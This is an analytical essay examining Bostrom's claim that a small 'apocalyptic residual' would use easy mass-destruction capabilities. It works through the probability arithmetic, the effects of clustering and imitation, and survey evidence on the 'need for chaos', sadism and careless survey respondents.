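# Would a small fraction of people use a capability for mass destruction?

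## What is the claim about a small destructive fraction?

Several writers on catastrophic risk argue that if enough people had the power to kill millions, a few would use it, even if very few people wanted to. The best-known version of the argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are difficult and expensive to produce, which is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no private group ever has. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In his imagined history, the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tries to keep the discovery quiet but fails. He cannot persuade colleagues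 to stop publishing without telling them why. A ban on nuclear physics would lead students and sacked professors to guess at the reason, and some would guess right. Scientists in other countries would make the same discovery on their own, and no government could confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries. Before long, a great many people could destroy a city. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who are merely curious would destroy many cities.

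Almost nobody would want to blow up a city, but if billions of people could, the few who wanted to might still number in the thousands. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do it and that no threat of punishment would stop them. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. He offers no survey or count to support the figure, which is his judgement of what people are like.

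The claim is also conditional, since it concerns what people would do if they had a capability for mass destruction. Bostrom leaves open whether anything like the glass-and-battery bomb could be discovered, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the world is safe from ruinous inventions. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls such inventions "recipes for ruin". He calls the optimistic alternative the Friendly World Hypothesis, which is roughly that humanity is extremely unlikely to discover a capability that makes its own end near-inevitable. Someone could accept this hypothesis because they believe physics and biology contain no such recipe, and still expect that somebody would use one if it were found.

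### What has to come together for an attack

Four things have to coincide in one person or small group. They must want to kill on that scale. They must have access, meaning that they could use the capability in practice, given their skill, materials and tools. They must persist through boredom, fear and second thoughts until the work is finished. And the attempt must succeed, meaning that the weapon works and nobody stops it in time.

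In the easy-nukes story, almost everyone has access, the job is short, and the bomb works, so only a lack of desire to attack could limit the number of attacks. Real groups have faced more obstacles. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. They had the desire and a good deal of persistence, but they lacked access and weapons that worked.

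How much the later stages matter depends on how many there are. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) presents a simple model of biological attacks in which an actor must get through a series of steps between the intention and the event. Powerful actors are more likely to pass any given step, but weak actors are far more numerous. In the model, the most likely culprit is a powerful actor when there are many steps, but weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

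An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a government programme has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, an amateur has a 50 per cent chance, and a hundred amateurs try for every such programme. With ten steps, the programme has about a 35 per cent chance of succeeding, while the hundred amateurs together can expect only about 0.1 successes. With two steps, the programme's chance rises to 81 per cent and the amateurs can expect 25 successes, even though nobody has become more malicious.

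### Rare people rather than typical ones

A mass-destruction capability is a means by which one person or a small group could kill many thousands of people or more. The dispute is over the willing fraction, which is the share of a stated population that would try to use such a capability within a stated time if they had it. One in a million adults is a different claim from one in a million trained virologists, so the population has to be specified. The fraction also depends on the length of time, and will be larger over a thirty-year career than over a single year because people change.

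In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković presses this last point. He compares the dangerous few to the richest 1 per cent, whose membership changes from year to year, and warns against imagining a fixed list of names. He cares most about which experiences and traits bring a person into the group, and he finds that Bostrom wrote little about this.

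The claim could hold even if the typical person is entirely decent, because it concerns a tiny fraction of a very large population. Bostrom thinks it almost follows from the law of large numbers. The claim is hard to study because such people would be so rare. If one person in a million were willing to use such a capability, a study of a thousand randomly chosen volunteers would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including even one of them.

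The danger from states is different because it comes from incentives that would move almost anybody in their leaders' position. In a scenario that Bostrom calls "safe first strike", whichever nuclear power attacks first escapes serious retaliation, so each government has reason to strike before the other does. Leaders with ordinary values, even those who would much prefer peace, might attack out of fear. If only one in a million of the actors able to launch such a strike would choose to, a world with a handful of these actors would face little risk of one. With easy nukes, one in a million is enough to create the danger because so many people have access.

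The two dangers overlap a little in practice. Individuals operate a state's weapons, and Bostrom cites the former US war planner Daniel Ellsberg's claim that the United States delegated launch authority several rungs down the chain of command for a significant part of the Cold War. An officer who fired a missile out of private despair would count among the rare individuals, even though the missile belonged to a government.

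### Degrees of willingness

Bostrom calls the dangerous few the "apocalyptic residual", meaning people who would act in ways that bring down civilisation "even at high cost to themselves". His definition is about what people would do rather than what they want, and the motives he lists include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. An extortionist who destroys a city, for example, may want civilisation to survive so that they can spend the money. Ćirković reads the term more narrowly, as referring to people who desire the devastation of civilisation.

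It is therefore safer to distinguish the willing fraction from the apocalyptic residual. The willing fraction includes anyone who would try to use a mass-destruction capability, for any reason. Some of these people would stop far short of threatening civilisation, and some would give up if they expected to suffer greatly for it.

Willingness varies in at least three ways, and a person can be high on one and low on another. One is how much harm to themselves and their loved ones a person will accept. A person at the low end would send money anonymously to a doomsday project but risk nothing else, while a person at the high end would accept their own death and the deaths of people they love. How much harm an attacker must accept depends partly on the weapon. A bomber can leave before a timed bomb explodes, but a contagious disease may spread back to the attacker's own family.

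People also differ in how likely success must be before they would act. Some would act only if they were sure that the attempt would work and that their own part would be decisive, while others might give years of their lives to raise the odds of a catastrophe by a percentage point. This difference matters most for slow or unreliable capabilities, which would deter everyone in the first group.

The aim varies too. A person may want to kill a great many people, perhaps from one hated group, while their own side survives. Another may want society to collapse but some people to survive. Omnicidal intent, the wish to kill all of humanity, is narrower than either. People can also cause more harm than they intend. Somebody who released a highly contagious pathogen to punish one city would have no way of keeping it there.

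So there is no single willing fraction. It should shrink as an act takes more money or effort, puts the attacker at more risk and does more harm. Bostrom makes a version of this point about malicious hackers, some of whom have already cut off cities' services for ransom. He thinks they share some motives with his hypothetical bombers, but he grants that surely far fewer people would use or threaten to use a nuclear weapon than would hack.

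### Ease against destructiveness

Bostrom calls a technology like the glass-and-battery bomb a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning that it is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilisation with it. He assumes a world with roughly today's institutions, in which police cannot reliably catch every plotter in advance and no global body can reliably make states cooperate.

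Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. He estimates that this percentage is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. By his figures, world GDP fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. An attack could therefore kill a million people and still be far below his threshold, so someone can accept that rare individuals would commit such attacks without accepting that civilisation would fall.

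Whether a technology is a Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to use and how destructive it is, and more of one makes up for less of the other. In one of Bostrom's variations on his story, anyone could make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which would clearly be a Type-1 vulnerability. Hundreds of bombers could each destroy a city without coordinating or even knowing of one another, even though no single bomber could easily destroy hundreds of cities without getting caught.

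Bostrom then makes the bomb harder to build. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to produce one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. He thinks this might not qualify. A well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive.

In "Moderately easy bio-doom", a team of five with the same skills still needs a year of work, but the result is now a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. Bostrom expects civilisation to end in this scenario, probably within a few years. One success is enough, so this could happen even though most would-be attackers lack the patience or the talent, as long as one group has both.

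### From Bill Joy to the AI companies

The fear that science might let humanity destroy itself is older than this claim. The EA Forum's entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces it to Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech in the House of Lords, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, in which he asked whether a scientific society must destroy itself. Russell was thinking of war between states, and his remedy was to abolish war.

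The turn towards individuals is clear in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had for a time required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". He also worried that these technologies could copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off once. Joy was thinking of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and badly injured a friend of Joy's. He remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a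 molecular biologist.

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, tried to quantify the worry. His model has one parameter for how lethal a civilisation's biotechnology is and another for its psychology and social conditions. Human civilisation's median survival time in the model is decades to centuries, even when the psychological parameter is set to values he considers optimistic. Bostrom's paper appeared two years later, and Nielsen regards it as the first in-depth analysis of an idea that many people had already had.

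Later writers identified AI as a possible source of access. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a research team that releases a biological AI system hoping to save lives, and so gives a tool to someone who wants a weapon. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, quotes Joy at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He recalls that Joy's essay affected him profoundly when he read it 25 years earlier, though he thinks Joy was too pessimistic. He fears that AI will give skill to people who have so far had only the motive, and that "sooner or later one of them will do it".

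In June 2026 Amodei and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and Meta Superintelligence Labs signed an open letter that warned of AI-assisted biological weapons and called for stronger protections, as the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA reported in *Axios назвало найбільший страх розробників ШІ* (2026). The same article describes a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophe by 2030 at 12 per cent. The survey defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in economic damage, so the figure includes events in which few people die. The figure also depends on how many people want to cause mass destruction, whether they have access to the means, and how strong the world's defences are, so it can't be used on its own to estimate the fraction who are willing. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*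 (2026), quite a few scientists think present safeguards are enough, but that view is compatible with almost any estimate of how many people want to cause mass destruction.

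## Do large numbers alone guarantee that someone would do it?

Bostrom argues that human motives vary so much that for any action, however cruel or self-defeating, "there is some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action". He adds that a great many people would have access to a technology like easy nukes, and concludes that some of them would use it.

Bostrom writes that the conclusion "almost follows" from the law of large numbers if we assume that a randomly chosen person has a "small but appreciable" chance of being motivated to cause mass destruction. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a later essay by Bostrom and van der Merwe, is less cautious. It claims that there will "always" be a fraction of people with such a motive, and that any sufficiently easy tool of mass destruction is therefore "virtually certain" to lead to the devastation of civilisation. The essay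 leaves out the assumption that the chance is appreciable, and the argument fails without that assumption.

### The arithmetic

Suppose N people have access to the capability and a fraction p of them would try to use it within some period, say a year. The expected number of people who try is N × p. Each person refrains with probability 1 − p, so if people decide independently, the chance that all N refrain is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one person tries is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

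A large population does not guarantee an attempt, because the chance also depends on the fraction of people willing to make one. If that fraction is one in a million, the expected number of willing people among ten million is ten, and the chance of at least one attempt is 99.995 per cent. If the fraction is one in 100 million, the expected number is 0.1 and the chance is about 9.5 per cent.

When the fraction p is small, the chance that at least one of N people would do it depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number who would. That number is one for a million people if the fraction is one in a million, and for a billion people if it is one in a billion, so the chance is about 63 per cent in both cases.

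Sotos applies the same formula over many years. He supposes that E people, groups or states could each end civilisation, and that each has a chance P of doing so in any year. The chance that civilisation survives y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years. The formula also works for attempts. If each person with access has a one in 100 million chance of making an attempt each year, ten million such people have an even chance of producing at least one attempt within about seven years, though the first year will probably pass without one. This calculation assumes that the number of people and the yearly chance stay constant, which Sotos thinks is unlikely in a real civilisation.

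### What the law of large numbers leaves open

According to the law of large numbers, the proportion of times a chance event happens settles near its true probability over many independent repetitions. In a large enough group, then, the proportion of people who are willing will be close to p, even if p is zero. The theorem gives no reason to think that p is larger than 1/N, roughly the level at which an attempt becomes more likely than not.

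A different principle, sometimes called the "law of truly large numbers", is closer to what Bostrom needs. MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* credits the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller with a version which says that with a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen. Bostrom makes the same point in a footnote, where he says that if many actors each have some independent probability of doing something, the chance that one of them does it approaches certainty as their number grows.

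This is correct for any fixed p above zero, but "large enough" means large compared with 1/p, and there are only about eight billion people. If p were one in a trillion, the expected number of willing people in the world would be 0.008. The population would have to be 125 times larger for that number to reach one.

The willing fraction, p, could also change as the number of people with access, N, grows. The first million people able to use a new biological technique might mostly be trained biologists, unlike most of the next hundred million. Nobody knows which group would have the higher willing fraction. If p halved each time N doubled, the expected number of attempts would stay the same.

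So the argument rests on Bostrom's guess that p is more than one in a million. He made a stronger claim in *How civilization could destroy itself*, a 2019 TED interview. According to Amara's transcript, he said that in any population of a million people there will always be some who would choose to use such power. A fraction of exactly one in a million isn't enough for that, because a random group of a million would have about a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody willing. For 99 per cent of such groups to contain at least one willing person, the fraction would have to be about 4.6 in a million.

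Bostrom's conclusion about easy nukes, that hundreds of people would each destroy a city, requires much less. If all eight billion people had access, one in ten million would be 800 attackers. His conclusion would therefore still hold if his estimate were ten times too high, but not if it were ten thousand times too high.

The other figures in this literature are also assumptions. Sotos describes an earlier model by the researcher J. Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a deadly biological agent. Sotos also tries several values of his own. He calculates that if a million people had the means to end civilisation, each person's yearly chance of using them would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk to 1 per cent over ten years. He thinks this is "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature", but he has no measurements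 to support that view. Among a million people, a yearly chance of one in a billion each would lead on average to one attempt every thousand years, and a chance of one in a million would lead to one every year.

### Could the fraction be zero?

The premise that for every act there is someone who would do it is false if it covers every act that anyone could describe. There are far more possible acts than people. For example, probably nobody has ever spent thirty years copying out railway timetables in order to burn the copies on retirement, although nothing prevents it and it would harm no one. Most acts this specific probably have nobody who would choose to do them.

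Mass killing differs from that arbitrary act because hatred, revenge and despair are common, and some people who feel them kill. Whether anyone would carry out a particular attack depends partly on how many other unusual traits it requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 10,000 would like to kill on a vast scale, one in 1,000 would accept the deaths of their own family, and one in 1,000 would keep working on such a project for years. If these traits were unrelated, one person in ten billion would have all three, and fewer than ten billion people are alive today.

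But the traits are probably related. Someone who wants vast numbers of people to die may be much more willing than most people to lose their own family, and more likely to persist. If one in ten people with this wish would accept their family's deaths, and one in ten of those would persist, the combined fraction is one in a million, or 8,000 people. The answer depends on how often the traits occur together, not just on how common each one is. The universal premise is therefore most believable for an attack like easy nukes, which requires few unusual traits, and least believable for a long project that would probably kill the attacker's family.

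Even if some fraction of people would use such a capability, that fraction could be a single person in a world of eight billion, and that person might not have access. How likely they are to have it depends on who we count as having access. Sotos searched a database of medical papers from 2008 to 2015 and found about 1.56 million people who had published work on genetic techniques, of whom about 180,000 had published at least five papers. He uses these numbers as a rough guide to how many people could exploit some future technique, and says that the number engineering artificial organisms is certainly far smaller.

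If exactly one person in the world were willing, the chance that they were among the 180,000 would be about one in 44,000. At Bostrom's rate of one in a million, the expected number of willing people among the 180,000 is 0.18, and the chance of at least one is about 16 per cent. Among all 1.56 million authors, the chance is about 79 per cent. These calculations assume that authors are as likely to be willing as anyone else.

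Some sceptics instead doubt the premise about access. Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), wrote that he had seen no data series showing that individuals or small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, planes or hacking. He also cited Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. But Hanson's doubt is about past trends, and Bostrom's argument is about what would happen if a technology broke with them.

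The claim that someone would cause a disaster is more plausible if it includes people who don't intend one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice, because the least cautious research group may determine the outcome. Bostrom describes a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which people who share good aims judge the evidence differently, and the one who misjudges it most acts alone. Sotos includes such cases in P, which covers stupidity, ineptitude and poor design as well as hatred. His P is therefore larger than the fraction of people willing to cause mass destruction, and could be well above zero even if nobody wanted to kill.

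### When people do not decide independently

The formula for the chance of at least one attempt assumes that people decide independently. But the same war, ideology or economic collapse can affect millions of people at once, and people copy one another. Attempts would then come in clusters, which changes the chance of at least one even if the average number stays the same.

Suppose that ten million people have access and that there is an average of one attempt a year among them. If people act independently and nothing changes from year to year, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one attempt in any given year. Now suppose that a crisis comes in one year out of ten, that one person in a million is willing during a crisis, and that nobody is willing at other times. A crisis year then has about ten attempts and other years have none. The average is still one attempt a year, but the chance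 of any attempt in a given year falls to about 10 per cent.

Clustering can raise or lower the risk, depending on how many attacks it takes to devastate civilisation. If one is enough, clustering lowers the risk because it leaves more years without an attack. If it takes a hundred attacks in a year and the average is ten, independent attackers would practically never reach the threshold. But if nearly all the attacks came in one year out of twenty, with about 200 in that year, there would be a 5 per cent chance of disaster every year.

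Ćirković proposes a shared cause of this kind. His "Ye Wenjie effect" is named after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual through its ideology and repression. His main illustration is fictional, so we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect. If he is right, though, the willing fraction could rise across a whole country at once, and an estimate from a calm period would be too low for a violent one.

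Differences between individuals have the opposite effect to shared causes. Sotos points out that, for a given average P, civilisation is less likely to survive if some people are much more dangerous than others. If the expected number of attempts is one, the chance of at least one attempt is 63 per cent when everyone is equally likely to act, but 100 per cent when one person is certain to act and nobody else ever would. Sotos gives the extreme case of someone who learns to use a technology specifically to end civilisation. His point doesn't apply to crises, which make everybody more dangerous at the same time.

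Imitation makes attempts cluster too. Suppose each attack, including imitations, inspires half an attack more on average. Each spontaneous attack then leads to an average of two attacks, counting itself. If there is one attack a year on average, only half an attack a year is spontaneous, and the chance of at least one in a given year is about 39 per cent, instead of 63 per cent if all attacks were independent. Treating each past attack as an independent decision would therefore overestimate how often a year has at least one.

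In practice, imitation would probably also raise the average. Bostrom thinks it especially plausible that some people would take an action if it is a "culturally salient affordance", roughly an option that everybody knows about and can imagine taking. He expects that after one nuclear attack by an individual, destroying a city would become such an option everywhere. This is a good reason to think a second attack would be more likely than the first, and it may help to explain how one attack could lead to hundreds. But it gives little reason to expect the first, since the first attacker would have no such attack to copy. They would have to think of the idea themselves or get it from fiction or smaller attacks.

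A first attack would also change what governments do. In Bostrom's story, they confiscate materials and put whole communities under surveillance, which should reduce the number of people with access. Ćirković fears heavy surveillance would create some of the totalitarian conditions he thinks radicalise people. A crackdown could therefore lower N but raise p, and their product might rise or fall.

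### What halving the willing fraction would do

Bostrom thinks that halving the number of willing people would plausibly reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. He doesn't set out the calculation, but he reasons that we are very uncertain how many willing people it would take to devastate civilisation. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks it may be roughly as likely to let them kill a million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

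Civilisation falls if the number of willing people, W, is at least as large as the number needed for devastation, R. Suppose that R lies within a range of k orders of magnitude and is equally likely to be in each, so that 1 to 10 is as likely as 10 to 100. Halving W changes the outcome only if R lies between W/2 and W. A factor of two is about 0.30 of an order of magnitude, so halving W lowers the probability that civilisation falls by about 0.30/k. That is 10 percentage points if k is 3 and 5 points if k is 6, which matches Bostrom's figures.

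Suppose R lies anywhere from one to a million, and W is 8,000, which is one in a million of the world's population. The chance of devastation is then about 65 per cent. Halving W to 4,000 reduces it to about 60 per cent, a drop of 5 points, or nearly 8 per cent of the original risk.

Halving the number of willing people from 8,000 to 4,000 could even make no difference. If each attacker killed a million different people, 1,200 successful attackers would be enough to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and the more destructive technologies on his list would need fewer. Either number of willing people would therefore be enough if they all succeeded. Ćirković thinks that even a Type-1 vulnerability probably requires some minimum number of people and some coordination between them. Halving could matter more if that minimum were higher, because 8,000 people might then be enough and 4,000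 too few.

Bostrom's calculation fails when willing people are so rare that there may be none with access. Bostrom and van der Merwe argue that halving the residual would not halve the risk because, in many cases, a lone individual could devastate civilisation. That is right if many willing people have access, since halving their number would still leave many. If the expected number is only 0.1, halving the residual almost halves the chance that there is even one. The table shows this for a technology with which one attempt is enough to devastate civilisation.

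| Expected number of attempts (Np) | Chance of at least one | Chance after halving p | Reduction in risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 77.7% | 18% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 39.3% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 49% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 50% |

Halving N would have the same effect as halving p, because the chance depends on their product. How much either reduces the risk depends on the period. If the expected number of attempts is 0.1 a year, halving p cuts the risk in the first year by almost half. Over thirty years the expected number is three, and halving p reduces the risk by only 18 per cent. Halving p also doubles the median wait for the first attempt, from about seven years to about fourteen, which could be long enough to develop a defence.

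Bostrom allows that when a dangerous biological technique is new, perhaps only specialists in a particular type of lab could use it, and closer screening of applicants could make a meaningful difference for the first few years. If there were 10,000 such specialists and one in a million was willing to cause mass destruction, the expected number of willing specialists would be 0.01, and screening out half of the willing people would halve the risk.

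## How many people say they want destruction?

Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess, and one way to check it is to ask people. Researchers have asked whether people want society to burn, whether they would like to make others suffer, and whether evil people should suffer forever. The shares who agree mostly range from about 3 per cent to over 20 per cent, and even 3 per cent is 30,000 times Bostrom's figure. But the questions are about something much milder than mass killing, and some people answer them carelessly.

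### The Need for Chaos

Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, developed a scale to explain why some people spread damaging stories about politicians of every party. The scale measures "need for chaos", a wish to destroy the established order so that something new can begin. They theorize that people who crave status and feel shut out of society may expect to do better once the existing hierarchy has collapsed. Respondents rate seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Most people score low. In a first sample of 1,004 American adults, the average was 0.17 when scores were converted to a 0-to-1 range.

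In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues put the same seven statements to about 12,250 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in December 2018 and January 2019. Instead of choosing a cut-off score, they used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers. The analysis produced four groups. The last two columns of the table give each group's average agreement, out of 7, with two of the statements.

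| Group | US | UK | Canada | Australia | "I think society should be burned to the ground" | "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low Chaos | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Rebuilders | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% | 3.90 | 1.29 |
| Medium Chaos | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% | 3.69 | 4.14 |
| High Chaos | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% | 6.11 | 6.57 |

The Rebuilders lean towards tearing down institutions and starting again, but have almost no interest in destruction for its own sake. Their average rating for the statement about burning society to the ground is just below the midpoint of 4, so the typical Rebuilder doesn't agree with it. Arceneaux and colleagues add the Rebuilders to the High Chaos group to get a total of 15 to 19 per cent who crave chaos to some degree, but they think many of these people imagine rebuilding society without violence.

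The High Chaos group is more worrying. Its members agree most strongly with the statements about pointless destruction, and in both the US and the UK they were more likely than the Low Chaos group to say they would join an illegal protest. But none of the seven statements is about whether the respondent would hurt anybody. The statement closest to mass killing is about fantasising that a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. The respondent takes no action in that fantasy.

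Later studies found similar attitudes. *A need for chaos powers some Americans' support for Elon Musk* (Young and Arceneaux, 2025) describes a University of Delaware survey of 1,600 Americans in February and March 2025. The survey used four of the statements, and fewer than 20 per cent of respondents agreed with each one. People with high scores reported more trust in Donald Trump and in Musk, who was then advising the government on cutting its own agencies. So for some of them, wanting to burn things down may mean supporting a politician who promises upheaval.

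*Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026) tested a German version of the scale on 817 people. The answers fell into two factors, enjoying destruction and seeking chaos in order to rebuild. The two were strongly correlated, so the line between Rebuilders and the High Chaos group may be less sharp than the four-country study suggests. High scorers were also more inclined to justify political violence and to say they would use illegal or violent means themselves. This is some evidence that the scale measures something relevant to violence, but it only compares people's answers on one questionnaire with their answers on another.

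The answers also change over time. Petersen and colleagues retested people after intervals of about five weeks to ten months, and the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.7. That is fairly stable, but people could still move in and out of the top group, as Ćirković expects them to move in and out of the apocalyptic residual.

### Wanting other people to suffer

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus, Harris and colleagues asked more extreme questions of 3,082 adults in the US, the UK, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. One statement was that if hell doesn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Another was that the respondent would, if they could, personally create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever.

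The final sample included only 1,084 of the participants, about 35 per cent. Participants had to pass two attention checks, say that they had answered honestly and give a plausible age. Their answers also had to be consistent, which excluded anyone who said that 80 per cent of people deserve extremely happy lives and 60 per cent deserve unbearable pain forever.

The main results count only people who agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. The share for the statement about creating hell was 11 to 14 per cent in the US, the UK and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The share for the statement about personally creating a system of eternal pain was 7 to 11 per cent in the first three countries and 16 to 23 per cent in the other three.

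Critics objected that the Chinese participants had answered much less carefully than the British and American ones, so even the filtered Chinese sample might contain many careless answers. The survey team replied that someone choosing at random would rarely meet all three conditions, and that the share who met them hardly changed when they dropped the attention checks. "Forever" was the last of 11 options, and three of the seven points on the agreement scale counted as agreeing, so a purely random respondent would qualify about 4 per cent of the time. Random clicking alone therefore can't explain rates of 11 to 25 per cent.

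But careless people don't always click at random. Some agree with everything or keep choosing the last option, and they would qualify much more often. The Pakistani sample shows how much the results depend on the filters. Only 13 per cent of the Pakistani participants passed the checks. Of those, 51 per cent agreed that we should create hell, 25 per cent agreed and also chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent met all three conditions.

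Sincere answers are hard to interpret too. Althaus and colleagues suspect that many respondents read quickly to earn more per hour and took the question to be whether they were for or against evil people. Others may think of hell mainly as a deterrent. Even those who meant what they said were endorsing the punishment of people they consider wicked, which is different from wanting to kill everyone in a city. That wish could still lead them to support mass killing if they came to see a whole population as wicked.

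Surveys of "dark" personality traits such as sadism, spite and psychopathy measure something closer to ordinary malice. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on how common these traits are, uses answers from over 37,000 people in more than 30 countries. In that dataset, 16.7 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 per cent said they would take a punch if it meant that someone they disliked would receive two. Almost 12 per cent disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable.

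The first two answers are relevant here because they express a willingness to suffer harm, and Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would act even if it greatly harmed themselves. But the harms in these answers are a punch and a trip to hell, and many respondents presumably don't believe in hell. "Some people" could also mean one abusive former partner.

Estimates of how many people have a personality disorder vary widely with the definition. *What is malevolence?* cites a meta-analysis of 16 samples that puts psychopathy at 4.5 per cent of adults across all the tests used, but at 1.2 per cent on the Psychopathy Checklist, which gives more weight to criminal behaviour. In one American survey of 43,093 people, the prevalence of narcissistic personality disorder was 6.2 per cent if at least one symptom had to cause problems in a person's life, and 1.0 per cent if every symptom counted towards the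 diagnosis had to. On any of these figures, millions of people have these traits, and nearly all of them will never try to kill anyone, so the prevalence of psychopathy is a poor estimate of the fraction of people willing to cause mass destruction.

### How careless answers create false support

Many surveys recruit people online and pay them small rewards, so some respondents click through as fast as they can. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew Research Center study, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 respondents about four things that almost certainly weren't true of them. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, which would be about 27 million American adults. Nine per cent said they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, 8 per cent that they had served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were ever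 built, and 6 per cent that they used a social media platform Mercer had made up. Eighteen per cent claimed at least one of the four.

Bogus respondents also tend to say yes whatever the question. In Mercer's survey, 7 per cent answered yes to at least ten of fifteen questions, many of them about uncommon things. In an earlier Pew study, the share was 8 per cent among online volunteers but only 1 to 2 per cent in panels recruited by random sampling.

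This is a serious problem for the Need for Chaos results, because agreeing with any of the seven statements raises a person's score, so someone who agrees with everything will land in the High Chaos group. The American High Chaos respondents were more likely than the Low Chaos group to agree that all further immigration should stop and that the death penalty is never justified. They were also more likely to say they would work for a political party, join a lawful protest and join an illegal one. Angry people with unusual politics might answer like that, but so would people who say yes to everything. Yes-saying explains the British results less well, because the High Chaos respondents there were much less likely than the Low Chaos group to say they would vote.

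Petersen and colleagues tried to deal with yes-saying by adding two statements in favour of order, and found that the distribution of scores looked very similar. This is only weak reassurance, because if the score is a simple average, a person who strongly agreed with all nine statements would still get 0.78 out of 1.

Careless or false answers may also partly explain two other patterns in the data. The High Chaos group was larger in Canada and Australia than in the US and the UK, but a different company ran the surveys in those two countries, and its panel may have contained more careless people. High scorers are also disproportionately young and male. Mercer found that respondents who claimed to be young or male were more likely to fail his trap questions, and he thinks that many bogus respondents lie about their age. In an earlier experiment by the Pew Research Center, 12 per cent of online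 volunteers who said they were under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Arceneaux and colleagues recognised part of the problem, and mostly set aside the Medium Chaos group after finding that its American and British members tended to admit that they didn't take surveys seriously.

Careless answers have had a large effect on research into political violence. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2021), in *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence*, criticise a common survey question that asks how much violence is justified in advancing a party's goals. The five options run from "Not at all" to "A great deal", and researchers had counted all but the first as support. Somebody who picks at random will therefore appear to support violence 80 per cent of the time. If 31 per cent of people answered at random and nobody supported violence, a survey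 would still report support of 24.8 per cent.

The team chose 31 per cent because that share of participants failed a simple test in their first study, which was to read a short news story about a political attack and name the state where it happened. Those who failed reported more support for violence in all four of the team's experiments. The researchers also offered a neutral middle option and described specific crimes, because one respondent may take "violence" to mean a shove and another murder. According to *Many people hugely overstate Americans' support for political violence*, an interview with Westwood, the published version of the paper put the median of earlier estimates at 18.5 per cent and the median of the team's own at 2.9 per cent.

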